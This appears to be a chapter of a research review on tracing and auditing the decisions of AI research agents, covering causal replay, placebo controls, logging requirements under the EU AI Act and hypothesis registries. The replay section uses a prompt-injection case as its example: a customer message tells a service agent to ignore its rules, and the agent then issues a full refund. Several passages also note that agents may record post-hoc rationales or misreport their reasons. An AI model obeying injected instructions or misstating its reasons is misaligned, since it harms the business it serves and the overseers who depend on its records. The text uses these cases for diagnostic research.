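The agents averaged 0.192, better than the 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often such results usually passed, so they had some foresight. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw the paper and the proposed experiments but none of the agents' reasoning, did about as well. The agents' average was better by 0.006, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. The copy could read the hypothesis behind each experiment, so this comparison doesn't measure what the hypothesis contributed. It suggests that the agents' further reading and reasoning added little to their forecasts.

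A prediction can miss its threshold even when the result supports the explanation behind it. In Kanke's study, four agents tested whether a language model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Model reviewers judged that all four results supported the idea. Three agents had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, and their predictions passed. The fourth had set it at 8 points, and its prediction failed. A laboratory would learn more from comparing predicted and measured effect sizes than from counting passes.

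Making predictions doesn't necessarily improve an agent's research, either. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents had to predict a range for their code's score. The scores fell inside the range only 32–61% of the time, depending on the version of the system, and most of the misses were below it. The agents' predictions didn't improve during a run, and removing the prediction step didn't harm the results. The predictions were still useful to readers because they showed that the agents expected too much of their own code.

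When a model's forecast is correct, a reader can't assume that its written reasoning was the cause. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained a model to estimate the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, based on results from related experiments. One version reasoned in writing before giving a probability, and another gave the probability immediately. Both became much more accurate with training, but the version that reasoned in writing did slightly worse.

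The link between stated reasons and outcomes is closer when the explanation itself generates the prediction. In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents write each hypothesis as a causal model, a set of equations for how some quantities affect others. The agent keeps several rival models, looks for an experiment for which they predict different results, and records those predictions before running it. Afterwards, it revises the models that were wrong. In simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of physics, the system reduced GPT-5.5's prediction error from 0.0283 to 0.000277, roughly a hundredfold. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from recording predictions in advance.

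Zhao and colleagues argue that this commitment prevents post-hoc rationalisation. It stops an agent from claiming that a hypothesis predicted a result when it had predicted something else. But the agent could still have chosen the experiment for a reason it never recorded, and a successful prediction wouldn't reveal that.

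## How can one establish which step drove an outcome?

The cause of an agent's choice may lie many steps earlier in the run, in a document the agent read or a result it misinterpreted. A run log lists these steps in order, but someone still has to work out which of them caused the choice.

### The step that acts and the step that decides

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. It makes the decision at the second step, though a reader may blame the third because that is when the money leaves. In a research run, the command that starts a robot on a copper sample may likewise only carry out an earlier decision.

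Language models have been poor at finding the decisive step by reading traces. Shah reports that the best accuracy on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, was about 14%. That figure is a rough guide at best, because the benchmark's headline accuracy averages four different test settings, as Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, and newer models may do better.

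The answer keys of such benchmarks are also disputable, because they record someone's judgement of which step was decisive. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step is right 67–96% of the time on existing benchmarks. On failures where a rerun could confirm the decisive step, the same strategy did little better than chance. A high score can therefore come from a regularity in the answer key.

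Readers also tend to overlook steps that matter only because of what they lead to. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer 1,000 questions from HotpotQA. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but didn't give her party. That passage wasn't enough to answer the question, but the agent needed her name for its next search, which found the party.

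The researchers deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the rest of the search. In 36% of 23,322 cases, the document hadn't helped a separate model answer the question, but removing it made the agent's search worse. A document's usefulness to that separate model had almost no correlation with its effect on the search (−0.026). Some deletions may have made the search worse by chance, because removing even an irrelevant passage changes the prompt and can change what a model does next.

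### Running the agent again from the middle

Causal Agent Replay, which Shah published in June 2026, looks for the decisive step by experiment. The run log supplies the exact state before a step, including the instructions, the tool descriptions and the full history. A tester returns the agent to that state, changes something, and lets it continue to the end. Because a model's choices vary, the tester repeats this many times and compares the outcomes with the original one. The tool offers five kinds of change:

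| Operation | What changes | Example in a catalyst search |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The same model decides again from the same state | The selector picks a metal again |
| Force an action | The tester decides instead of the model | The selector has to pick zinc |
| Replace an observation | A tool returns something else | Copper's yield reads 20% instead of 60% |
| Edit the context | The earlier history differs | The critic's objection to nickel is missing |
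| Change the policy | Another model takes over from this step | A newer model makes the remaining choices |

Zhang and Wu edited the context when they rewrote rationales, and Xu and colleagues replaced observations when they swapped scores. For finding the decisive step, Shah relies mainly on redrawing, which changes nothing except the luck of one decision. The effect of redrawing step $k$ is

$$E_k = P(\text{bad outcome} \mid \text{redraw step } k) - y$$

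where $y$ is 1 if the original run ended badly and 0 if it didn't.

The difficulty is that the agent also makes every later decision again. Suppose that a tester reruns the refund agent 20 times from each step and gets these invented results:

| Step redrawn | Reruns that still end in a full refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 9 of 20 |
| Decide what to do | 8 of 20 |
| Issue the refund | 20 of 20 |
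| Write the confirmation | 20 of 20 |

Redrawing the lookup prevents the refund about as often as redrawing the decision, although nothing was wrong with the lookup. It helps only because the agent then makes the decision again and may decide differently. Shah's point-of-commitment rule therefore selects the latest step at which redrawing has a detectable effect, meaning that the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero. Here that step is the decision, because redrawing any later step does not prevent the refund.

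This rule can select only from the agent's own steps. The instruction in the customer's message isn't one of them, and the agent reads it again in every rerun. To find out whether the instruction caused the refund, the tester would have to remove it from the context. A research agent's choice could similarly come from a line in the scaffold's prompt, and redrawing the agent's decisions would never reveal that.

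Redrawing is also uninformative when the model makes the same choice every time. At minimal effort, MASTER's single agent started with silver in nearly every run. A redraw would almost always produce silver again and show an effect near zero, even though that choice determined the first experiment. Mahale advises reading each effect alongside the share of redraws that changed the action. If that share is zero, the tester hasn't measured the effect of the choice and could force a different metal instead.

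### When two steps fail together

Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. For example, it might misread a unit early on and later skip the check that would have caught the error. Getting either step right would have prevented the failure, so testing one step at a time gives misleading results.

Shah demonstrated this with an artificial run in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time. In the original run, both did. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, which reduces the chance of failure from 100% to 9%. Redrawing only the second reduces it to 30%. The two effects, 91 and 70 percentage points, add up to 161, but there are only 91 points to explain.

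The Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players who earned it together, avoids this double counting. The tester holds some steps at their original, mistaken actions, redraws the others and records how often the run fails:

| Steps held at their original actions | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| First only | 0.30 |
| Second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

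Holding the first step adds 0.21 to the chance of failure if the second is free to vary, and 0.70 if the second is already held. The first step's credit is the average of the two:

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = \frac{(0.30-0.09)+(1.00-0.30)}{2} = 0.455$$

The second step gets the same credit as the first, and together they account for exactly 0.91. Shah's program, which estimates these values from repeated reruns, gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step about zero. So the program works on a case with a known answer, but real runs are longer, and nobody knows the right division of credit for them in advance.

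### A step that does nothing can look decisive

In September 2026, Mahale examined the problem of redrawn later steps in a chain small enough to work out by hand. The chain has four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. The first three are fair coin tosses. Two of these, the first and third steps, are inert, which means that they have no connection to the outcome. The second step is a retrieval, such as fetching a document. The fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieval's value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call:

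$$y = 0.5\,a_{\text{retrieval}} + 0.5\,a_{\text{tool}}$$

In the run that Mahale analyses, the four values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome is 1.

A step's total effect is the average change in the outcome when a tester redraws that step and lets the later steps respond. If the later steps make fresh random choices, redrawing the first inert step also repeats the retrieval's coin toss. The outcome then averages 0.5, so the inert step has a total effect of −0.50, the same as the retrieval. Mahale proves that these two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so more reruns would never separate them.

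A tester can separate them by keeping the original random draws. A computer usually makes a random choice by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and comparing it with a probability. In this run the tool call drew 0.77, which is below 0.9, so it copied the retrieval. If the tester redraws the first inert step but reuses the number behind every later choice, the retrieval, tool call and outcome all stay at 1, so the inert step's effect is exactly zero. If the tester redraws the retrieval instead, it comes out as 0 half the time. The tool call copies it either way, so the outcome averages 0.5 and the effect is still −0.50.

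A step's direct effect is the part of its total effect that does not pass through later steps. To measure it, the tester redraws that step and forces all later steps to repeat their original actions. With the tool call fixed at 1, redrawing the retrieval gives an outcome of 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75. The retrieval's direct effect is therefore −0.25, and the remaining −0.25 of its total effect passes through the tool call.

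| Step | Total effect, fresh draws | Total effect, original draws | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inert step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second inert step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Reusing the original draws gives every inert step an effect of zero, but other steps can also get a zero. Suppose the tool call had drawn 0.95 and so reversed the retrieval. The retrieval would be 1, the tool call 0 and the outcome 0.5. If the tester changes the retrieval to 0 and keeps the 0.95, the tool call becomes 1 and the outcome is still 0.5. The retrieval is the decisive step, but its total effect is now zero because its effect through the tool call cancels its direct effect, which is still −0.25.

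This happens in one run out of ten. The cancellation is exact only because the retrieval and the tool call have equal weight in the outcome. Mahale kept the equal weights as the worst case, but partial cancellation seems likely in real pipelines. Mahale gives the example of a retrieved document that supports approving an application but also leads a later check to raise a flag. In a laboratory, the same paper might lead the proposer to suggest copper and give the critic its main objection.

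Mahale also compared the point-of-commitment rule with total effects based on the original draws. In all 60 runs of the chain, the rule selected the tool call, but the retrieval had the largest total effect in 52 of them. Mahale considers both answers defensible, since the outcome became fixed at the tool call but most of the difference came from the retrieval. Someone asking why a laboratory tested copper probably wants to hear about the retrieval. The rule's answer also depends on the number of reruns. The tool call's effect is usually only 0.05, so a handful of reruns would not detect it, and the rule would then select the retrieval.

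### ReplayRCA's placebo

ReplayRCA (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) tests whether one model can diagnose another's failure, using failed runs by agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. The diagnosing model reads the failed run, names a step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step and carries out the replacement. The original agent then continues from there five times.

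The agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without any help. The researchers therefore include a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action at the same step and then continues five times. The score is the difference:

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\text{successes with the replacement}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{5}$$

This excludes lucky recoveries and any effect of the restart itself. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though they had selected failures that tended to recur.

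In one case, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. Most of the diagnosing models rewrote the email the agent sent at step 43. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email, for a score of +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead raised the refund at step 42. The agent then failed in all five continuations, compared with three successes in five with the original refund. Without this placebo comparison, the higher refund would have seemed to make no difference, but it lowered the agent's success rate.

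Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, at +51.3 points over 62 failures, although none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Canale and Soulis describe the 27.7% as recovery that the placebo removes from every score, but their results imply that it removed only about 2 to 12 points for the models that answered every item. These models presumably tended to choose steps where the original action was the mistake, so repeating it left the agent little chance of recovering. The placebo makes more difference to a score when the diagnosis is poor.

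A similar control would help with Mahale's chain and wouldn't require the original random draws. The tester redraws a step in one set of reruns and keeps its original action in another, then redraws all later steps in both. For the first inert step, the outcome averages 0.5 either way, so the difference is zero. For the retrieval, it averages 0.95 with the original action and 0.5 with a redraw, a difference of −0.45. The difference is zero for the second inert step and −0.05 for the tool call. A tester who has already redrawn every step can get the same numbers by subtracting each figure in the fresh-draws column from the one above it.

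The retrieval still scores −0.45 in the runs where the tool call reversed its effect, so the cancellation no longer masks its influence. But that score is an average over what could have happened after the retrieval, so it doesn't measure what the retrieval contributed in the actual run.

A successful repair doesn't show where a failure began. If an agent fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, a correction at either step can produce the right refund. Canale and Soulis accept both corrections, which makes sense if the goal is a working agent. That isn't enough for a scientist who wants to know why a search went wrong, because forcing the agent to test gold at step 40 might make the search succeed even if it had relied on a misread paper since step 5.

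On the benchmark, when a diagnosis had to work, always choosing the last step did less well than choosing freely. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 points when it could choose any step, but +28.1 when it had to choose the last.

### What gets in the way in a laboratory

Shah used mock tools, and Canale and Soulis used a simulated shop that always responds the same way. A laboratory can't reset a cell culture or recover a sample that a robot has dissolved. The digital parts of a run may change too. Liu and Li (2026) warn in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services limit replay. For instance, a literature search from June may return different papers in December.

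The problem is smaller if the outcome is a single decision. To find out why an agent chose copper in the fifth round, a tester can stop each rerun as soon as the agent names a metal. The results of the first four rounds are already in the log, so if the tester changes only steps that came after those results, nobody has to repeat an experiment. Finding out why the whole search failed is harder, because agents in the reruns will choose metals that the laboratory never tested. Researchers can use a dataset in which every result is already known, as MASTER's developers did, or fill the gaps with a predictive model and accept its errors.

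Hosted language models don't always give the same response to the same request, even at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes the model take the most likely next token each time. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests at that setting produced 80 different responses. The responses were all the same for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge. They differed because the server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. When the lab used software that prevented batch size from affecting the results, all 1,000 responses were the same. A laboratory that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use such software, but a customer of a hosted model has no control over the server.

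A tester should therefore begin by replaying the run unchanged and counting how often the agent takes the same actions. Mahale's rule is to report no effect smaller than the variation between these replays.

Random draws are also much harder to reuse with text than with coin tosses. Once one word changes, the model gives different probabilities to the words that follow, so the same random number may select a different word. Mahale calculated how often two such choices would still agree if 18% of the probability had moved from some words to others. The best possible method keeps them the same 82% of the time. Just reusing the number achieved 63% in one case with a vocabulary of 32 words, but only 0.4% in a case with 100,000, which is closer to the size of a real model's vocabulary. These calculations used artificial probabilities, and nobody has yet tried the method on a language model, so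 a placebo is the more practical control for now.

Cost is another obstacle. Rerunning an agent $K$ times from each of its $n$ steps takes about

$$K\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

steps in total, so a run twice as long costs about four times as much to test. The failed runs in ReplayRCA averaged 66 steps. Ten reruns from every step of such a run would take about 22,000 steps, or 335 times as many as the run itself. Shapley values are worse, because there are more than a million ways to choose which of 20 steps to hold. Shah's program samples some of them within a fixed budget and accepts wider margins of error.

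Laboratories can save money by asking a model to pick out a few suspicious steps and replaying only those. However, the model's choices aren't very consistent. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice, it named the same step 74% of the time. This method would also miss any step that nobody suspected, such as the passage that supplied Linda Lingle's name.

Replaying a run can locate the decisive step, but it takes a separate test to establish whether the agent's stated reason affected its choice there, such as deleting that reason and running the choice again.

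### What the run log has to contain

Mahale worked out which records each of these calculations requires and drew up a specification. These are the main items:

| What to store | Why a tester needs it |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps, and which earlier output each one used | To restore everything that came before a step |
| The full input and output of every step | To have an original to compare with the altered version |
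| A fixed rule for scoring the outcome, with no model call in it | To keep a model judge's variation out of the results |
| The source of each random draw, identified by run and step | To reuse the draw after an earlier step has changed |
| The probabilities from which the model chose each token | To keep the original and altered runs as similar as possible |
| The exact model, software and hardware | To tell a real effect from a change in the equipment |
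| Whether each tool is safe to run again | To avoid placing a second order or using up a sample |
| What each tool read from outside, and when | To give the agent the same information again |

The first two items are enough to reconstruct what happened, and Mahale thinks most logging software already records that much. Replay needs the others. Recording the source of the random draws takes no extra effort if the developers plan for it, but nobody can add it afterwards. The token probabilities are the most burdensome item to record, and a tester can manage without them but will get less precise results. Nobody has yet tried to meet the specification in a working system, so the burden of recording each item is an estimate.

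A reasoning trace alone lacks much of what is on this list, including the full inputs and the software versions. Users of hosted models can't supply everything that is missing, because they don't control the random draws, can't see the hardware and often can't save the hidden reasoning.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of a high-risk AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. As Mahale observes, it doesn't extend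 to how the system produced its output, so an organisation could comply without knowing which step was decisive.

This right took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty to keep logs until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under the EU's product-safety laws. Mahale concludes that for 16 months people can demand explanations while nobody has to keep the records that might support them. But the regulation also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is debatable how much force the right has in the meantime.

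Even the postponed duty doesn't require a log that would allow replay. The European Commission's *Article 12* calls for automatic records that help identify risks and monitor the system. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Other providers can largely decide how much detail to keep.

Most AI research systems fall outside the AI Act because it excludes systems built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this exclusion. According to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the exclusion is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

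A pipeline built only to search for catalysts fits the exclusion. A general-purpose agent that a laboratory buys may not, because its developer also made it for other uses. Even if the agent isn't excluded, choosing a catalyst isn't a decision about a person, so it would give nobody a right to an explanation. For most research systems, therefore, laboratories, funders and journals decide whether the log should be good enough for someone else to replay.

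## Can the record be made to govern the decision?

Replaying a run to find out what caused a choice is slow and expensive. Designers can instead build a system that has to use the record to make the choice. If a program picks the next experiment by reading a recorded number, changing the number can change the experiment, and nobody needs hundreds of reruns to show that the number mattered.

Many agents that keep a structured record don't work this way. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that updates a belief at every step, consisting of a probability and a summary of the evidence. One model call produces both the belief $b$ and the next action $a$ from the whole history $m$:

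$$(a, b) = \text{LLM}(m)$$

The model can choose its action directly from the history, whatever it writes in the belief. The developers describe the belief as a scratchpad that they hope keeps the model's reasoning coherent. For the belief to govern the action, the step would need two parts:

$$b = \text{LLM}(m), \qquad a = g(b)$$

Here $g$ is a fixed program that reads only the belief. The belief would then fully explain the action, though not how the model arrived at the belief. Research systems differ in how much of the decision they leave to a program like $g$.

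### A registry with fixed thresholds

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi, two of MatAgent's developers, place some of an agent's reasoning under rules that software enforces. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), from July 2026, gives the agent a registry with an entry for each hypothesis. The entry holds a statement, a result that would test it, the hypotheses it grew out of, and the probability that it is true. The agent can add to the registry but can't overwrite or delete anything, and three rules limit what it can do:

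- It can change a probability only by attaching evidence. If the evidence is a computation or an analysis, the agent must certify that the method was adequate and the result valid. Otherwise the registry stores the evidence but leaves the probability alone.
- It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. It can also shelve a hypothesis that it can't test further.
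- It can refine or merge hypotheses only if they already have some evidence or a verdict.

The agent had to find out which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces predicts to be most stable, and why. One group of compounds was the double perovskites, in which two metals share one set of positions in the crystal. The metals can alternate in every direction, form layers or columns, or mix at random.

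The agent proposed the textbook idea that the arrangement depends on the metals' spin states and on the Jahn–Teller effect, a distortion that some metal ions cause in the crystal around them. It gave this hypothesis a probability of 0.50, at which the registry would have rejected either verdict. After testing it, the agent lowered the probability to 0.14 and marked the hypothesis as refuted. It also refuted a refined version, about how the two metals exchange and share electrons, after lowering its probability from 0.58 to 0.18. The agent finally settled on a rule based mainly on the difference in charge between the metals, with a probability of 0.96.

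### Who sets the probability?

The registry ensures that the agent states a probability of 0.2 or less before it calls a hypothesis refuted. But the agent chooses that probability itself. By Bayes' rule, evidence should change the odds on a hypothesis as follows:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if true})}{P(\text{evidence if false})}$$

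Lowering the probability of the Jahn–Teller hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.14 is justified if the evidence is about six times as likely when the hypothesis is false as when it is true. The registry does not require the agent to enter those two likelihoods, so an agent that had already decided to drop the hypothesis could still record 0.14 with a suitable rationale.

Recording a prediction in advance, as EvoSCM's agents do, makes this harder. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026), an agent that improves software must write a prediction before each edit, naming the belief being tested and the tasks it expects the edit to affect. It later grades the prediction against the results for each task, and refuted beliefs stay in a permanent history. But the agent still grades its own predictions and chooses its next edit.

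The starting probability in HEP also affects how easily a hypothesis can fail. Entirely new hypotheses started at 0.35 on average. Bringing one down to 0.2 takes evidence only about twice as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. Refined hypotheses started at 0.70 on average, so the evidence must be about nine times as likely. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81, already above the threshold for support, so the agent doesn't need to test them further to reach it.

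Every hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that either the agent gave high probabilities only when they were justified, or it didn't test those hypotheses severely enough. Refined and merged hypotheses build on earlier evidence, so high starting probabilities were probably justified for some of them. The agent also checked each final rule by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined. A tester could learn more by inserting a false hypothesis with a starting probability of 0.85 and seeing whether the agent's own tests lowered it.

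### The comparison with a planning agent

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared HEP with an agent that makes a plan, carries it out and revises it. Both agents used GPT-5.5 and the same scientific tools, and each completed three runs. Tests made up 83% of the planning agent's steps, and none of its steps were belief updates. In the HEP runs, the step after new evidence was a belief update 78% of the time.

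This difference was largely built into the experiment. The HEP agent had instructions on how to manage hypotheses and a tool for updating beliefs, while the planning agent had neither. The researchers counted a belief update whenever the HEP agent used the tool to change a probability, so the comparison mainly shows that GPT-5.5 will use such a tool. A fairer comparison would use a planning agent instructed to state a probability after every result. The experiment also compared the kinds of steps the agents took, not the accuracy of their answers.

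The registry can't control work that the agent never records in it. In one run with the older GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results to any hypothesis. Even an agent that records its work properly chooses its next test from the whole conversation. The registry may influence that choice, as the hypothesis register in Wainrib and colleagues' gene searches may have done, but no rule requires the agent to base the test on the probabilities.

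EpiCompass, a more recent system introduced in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), makes it harder for the agent to ignore results that conflict with its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a small program, which the scaffold runs on all past experiments, labelling each result as supporting it, conflicting with it or neutral. But a language model still turns the labels into probabilities and picks the next hypothesis from four candidates. Before the agent submits an answer, the scaffold shows it the complete record, but the agent can still confirm the answer unchanged.

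EpiCompass improved accuracy by up to 21% over the best rival method on a set of enzyme problems, and Yu and colleagues found that the belief updates contributed to its gains. A record can therefore improve an agent's decisions even if the agent doesn't have to follow it. But a reader who sees a hypothesis with a recorded belief of 0.6 can't conclude that the agent pursued it because of that number.

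### Moving the gate outside the agent

In HEP, the agent that proposes changing a probability also certifies the evidence for the change. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing this self-certification with automatic checks or an independent auditor. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) develops a version of this proposal for groups of agents.

A program called a router holds the group's official probabilities, and a contract written in advance lists the evidence that permits each kind of change. Agents can send one another any arguments, but a message can change the leading hypothesis only if it carries evidence that the router can verify, such as a signed tool output. If a message lacks such evidence, the router may lower the group's confidence but keeps the same leading hypothesis. For example, if two agents favour copper, their agreement alone can't make copper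 the leading hypothesis.

The router enforced this in 3,000 test cases without valid evidence, and the official answers stayed the same. In a separate test that supplied evidence on 200 scientific claims, accuracy was 53.0% with the contract and 49.0% for the baseline. The difference could be due to chance, since 20 answers improved and 12 got worse. A standard method that gave the model retrieved passages reached 61.5%, so strict control over belief changes didn't produce the highest accuracy.

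Alqithami notes that a signature proves where a piece of evidence came from, but not that it supports the hypothesis. The router also cannot control an agent's private reasoning, so the agent's message may still misreport why it favours copper.

### Weights for choosing the next experiment

A recorded number can also steer the search directly. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh, 2026) divides a search between two agents. A strategy agent distributes weight among four aims: staying near the best results, exploring unfamiliar regions, spreading out the candidates, and learning how the settings affect the results. A generation agent then uses these weights to choose the next settings.

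Weights like these would govern the choice if a program used them to score every candidate $x$:

$$S(x) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x)$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight on aim $k$, and $s_k(x)$ is how well candidate experiment $x$ serves that aim. In an invented example with two aims, one candidate scores 0.9 for closeness to the best result and 0.2 for exploration, while another scores 0.4 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first candidate wins by 0.69 to 0.52. Changing only the weights, to 0.4 and 0.6, makes the second win by 0.64 to 0.48.

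Almasi and colleagues describe their generation agent as optimising a weighted score of this kind, and they call the weights constraints rather than advice. But in their algorithm and sample prompts, the weights go into the prompt of a second language model, which writes the new settings. That model could ignore the weights or follow them only loosely. The experiments compare the two-agent design with a single agent, so they don't show how closely the second model followed the weights. A tester could check this by altering the weights and seeing whether the model's settings changed accordingly.

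The weights still made one mistake easy to see. On a standard test problem with a long, narrow valley, the search was making slow but correct progress when the strategy agent shifted weight towards exploration. The search ended up doing worse than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Almasi and colleagues conclude that the agent mistook slow progress for stagnation, but they had to infer this because the prompt allowed the agent to return only the weights, without reasons.

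### Probabilities computed from the data

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent, described earlier as an alternative to Co-Scientist, gives the numerical rule much more control. The program that weighs the language model's equations also chooses the next experiment, looking for one on which the leading equations disagree. In a simple version, the disagreement for experiment $\chi$ is

$$D(\chi) = \sum_m p(m)\,\big(\hat{y}_m(\chi) - \bar{y}(\chi)\big)^2$$

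where $p(m)$ is the weight of equation $m$, $\hat{y}_m$ is its prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the weighted average prediction. Suppose that three equations for the speed of an enzyme reaction, A, B and C, have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1:

| Experiment | A predicts | B predicts | C predicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the temperature | 10 | 20 | 10 | 24 |
| Add an inhibitor | 10 | 10 | 20 | 9 |

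The program raises the temperature. Swapping the weights of B and C would also swap the two disagreements, and the program would add the inhibitor instead. The recorded weights therefore explain the choice of experiment in the same way an acquisition function does.

The program's weights are a less reliable guide to the true mechanism, because it can weigh only the equations it has. In one of Murphy's enzyme searches, poor fits led the program to ask the language model for more equations at the 6th and 15th experiments. An equation added the second time cut the error sharply. Until then, the program had calculated its weights correctly, but for a set that lacked this equation, its best candidate. In another case, it settled on the wrong form of equation, with an error of 0.115, above the pass limit of 0.05, while a rival system reached 0.018.

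The language model can also affect the weights through the range it allows for each parameter. When the program uses the full Bayesian calculation, the evidence for an equation with one parameter $\theta$ and an allowed range of width $W$ is

$$Z = \frac{1}{W}\int L(\theta)\,d\theta$$

where $L(\theta)$ measures how well each value fits the data. Suppose that the data point clearly to a value near 5. If the model narrows the range from 0–100 to 0–10 after seeing them, the evidence rises tenfold, although the equation fits no better than before. Murphy warns about this and says that the weights aren't calibrated probabilities of the true mechanism. One remedy is to fix the ranges before seeing any results. The simpler BIC formula doesn't include the range, so it avoids this particular problem.

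### Do the recorded hypotheses have to be right?

Chen, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system bases its hypotheses on false results. Their system, FGSS-BO, adds a set of hypothesis cards to LLAMBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation in which a language model predicts each candidate's score and uncertainty. Each card names a past experiment, a change to one or two of its settings, and the expected effect on the outcome.

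A language model writes the cards and gives each hypothesis a starting support score, subject to a cap. After a direct test, a program compares the result with a control and updates the score $q$:

$$q_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} q + 0.12\,w & \text{if the change helped}\\ q - 0.08\,w & \text{if it made things worse}\end{cases}$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the test and control are poorly matched. In a search for better reaction conditions, one card contained a proposal to change the temperature. The yield in the test was 5.2 percentage points higher than in its control. With a weight of 0.5, that success was worth 0.06.

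The cards influence which candidates the system considers. They can also force a direct test in place of LLAMBO's choice, but only for a hypothesis with a support score of at least 0.55. Even a perfect test adds only 0.12 to that score, so the model's starting score can determine whether a hypothesis qualifies.

For the control, Chen and colleagues used a search for the best way to turn stem cells into pigmented cells of the retina. They looked up each result in a table of past experiments. In one condition, they shuffled the outcomes used to write and score the cards but left LLAMBO's own data unchanged. The table shows averages over six runs:

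| Version | Best score at the end | Average best score during the search |
|---|---|---|
| LLAMBO without cards | 0.691 | 0.494 |
| A prose summary in place of cards | 0.785 | 0.646 |
| Cards based on true outcomes | 0.813 | 0.640 |
| Cards based on shuffled outcomes | 0.786 | 0.675 |

True outcomes gave a slightly better final score and shuffled outcomes gave faster progress, but either difference could be due to chance. With shuffled outcomes, the system kept about three-quarters of its improvement over LLAMBO, so most of the benefit seems to have come from something other than accurate hypotheses, perhaps a more varied set of candidates.

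Six runs are too few to rule out a substantial benefit from accurate hypotheses. The 95% interval for the difference in final score is −0.023 to 0.085, and its upper end is about two-thirds of the total improvement over LLAMBO. The shuffled cards may also have led to different experiments that worked equally well, as may have happened when Gupta and colleagues shuffled BioDiscoveryAgent's results.

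The design of FGSS-BO helps explain the small effect. LLAMBO still had the true results, and in the unshuffled runs the cards overrode its choice in only 18 of 120 experiments. In a second task, improving the liquid in which muscle cells grow, the system reached an average final score of 1.73, against 1.28 for LLAMBO, without directly testing any hypothesis. Its cards contained hypotheses and support scores, but the improvement could not have come from testing those hypotheses.

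### Limiting the options

A record has more control over a decision when it restricts what the language model can choose. *CellScientist* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs programs to predict how drugs change the appearance of cells. In its controlled experiment, fixed rules determine which parts of the design need changing, based on the latest scores and past attempts. The language model then chooses from at most two permitted edits.

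Li and colleagues compared this with choosing the part to change at random. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual cell features, averaged over four settings:

| Designs tried | Advantage over random choice |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.004 |

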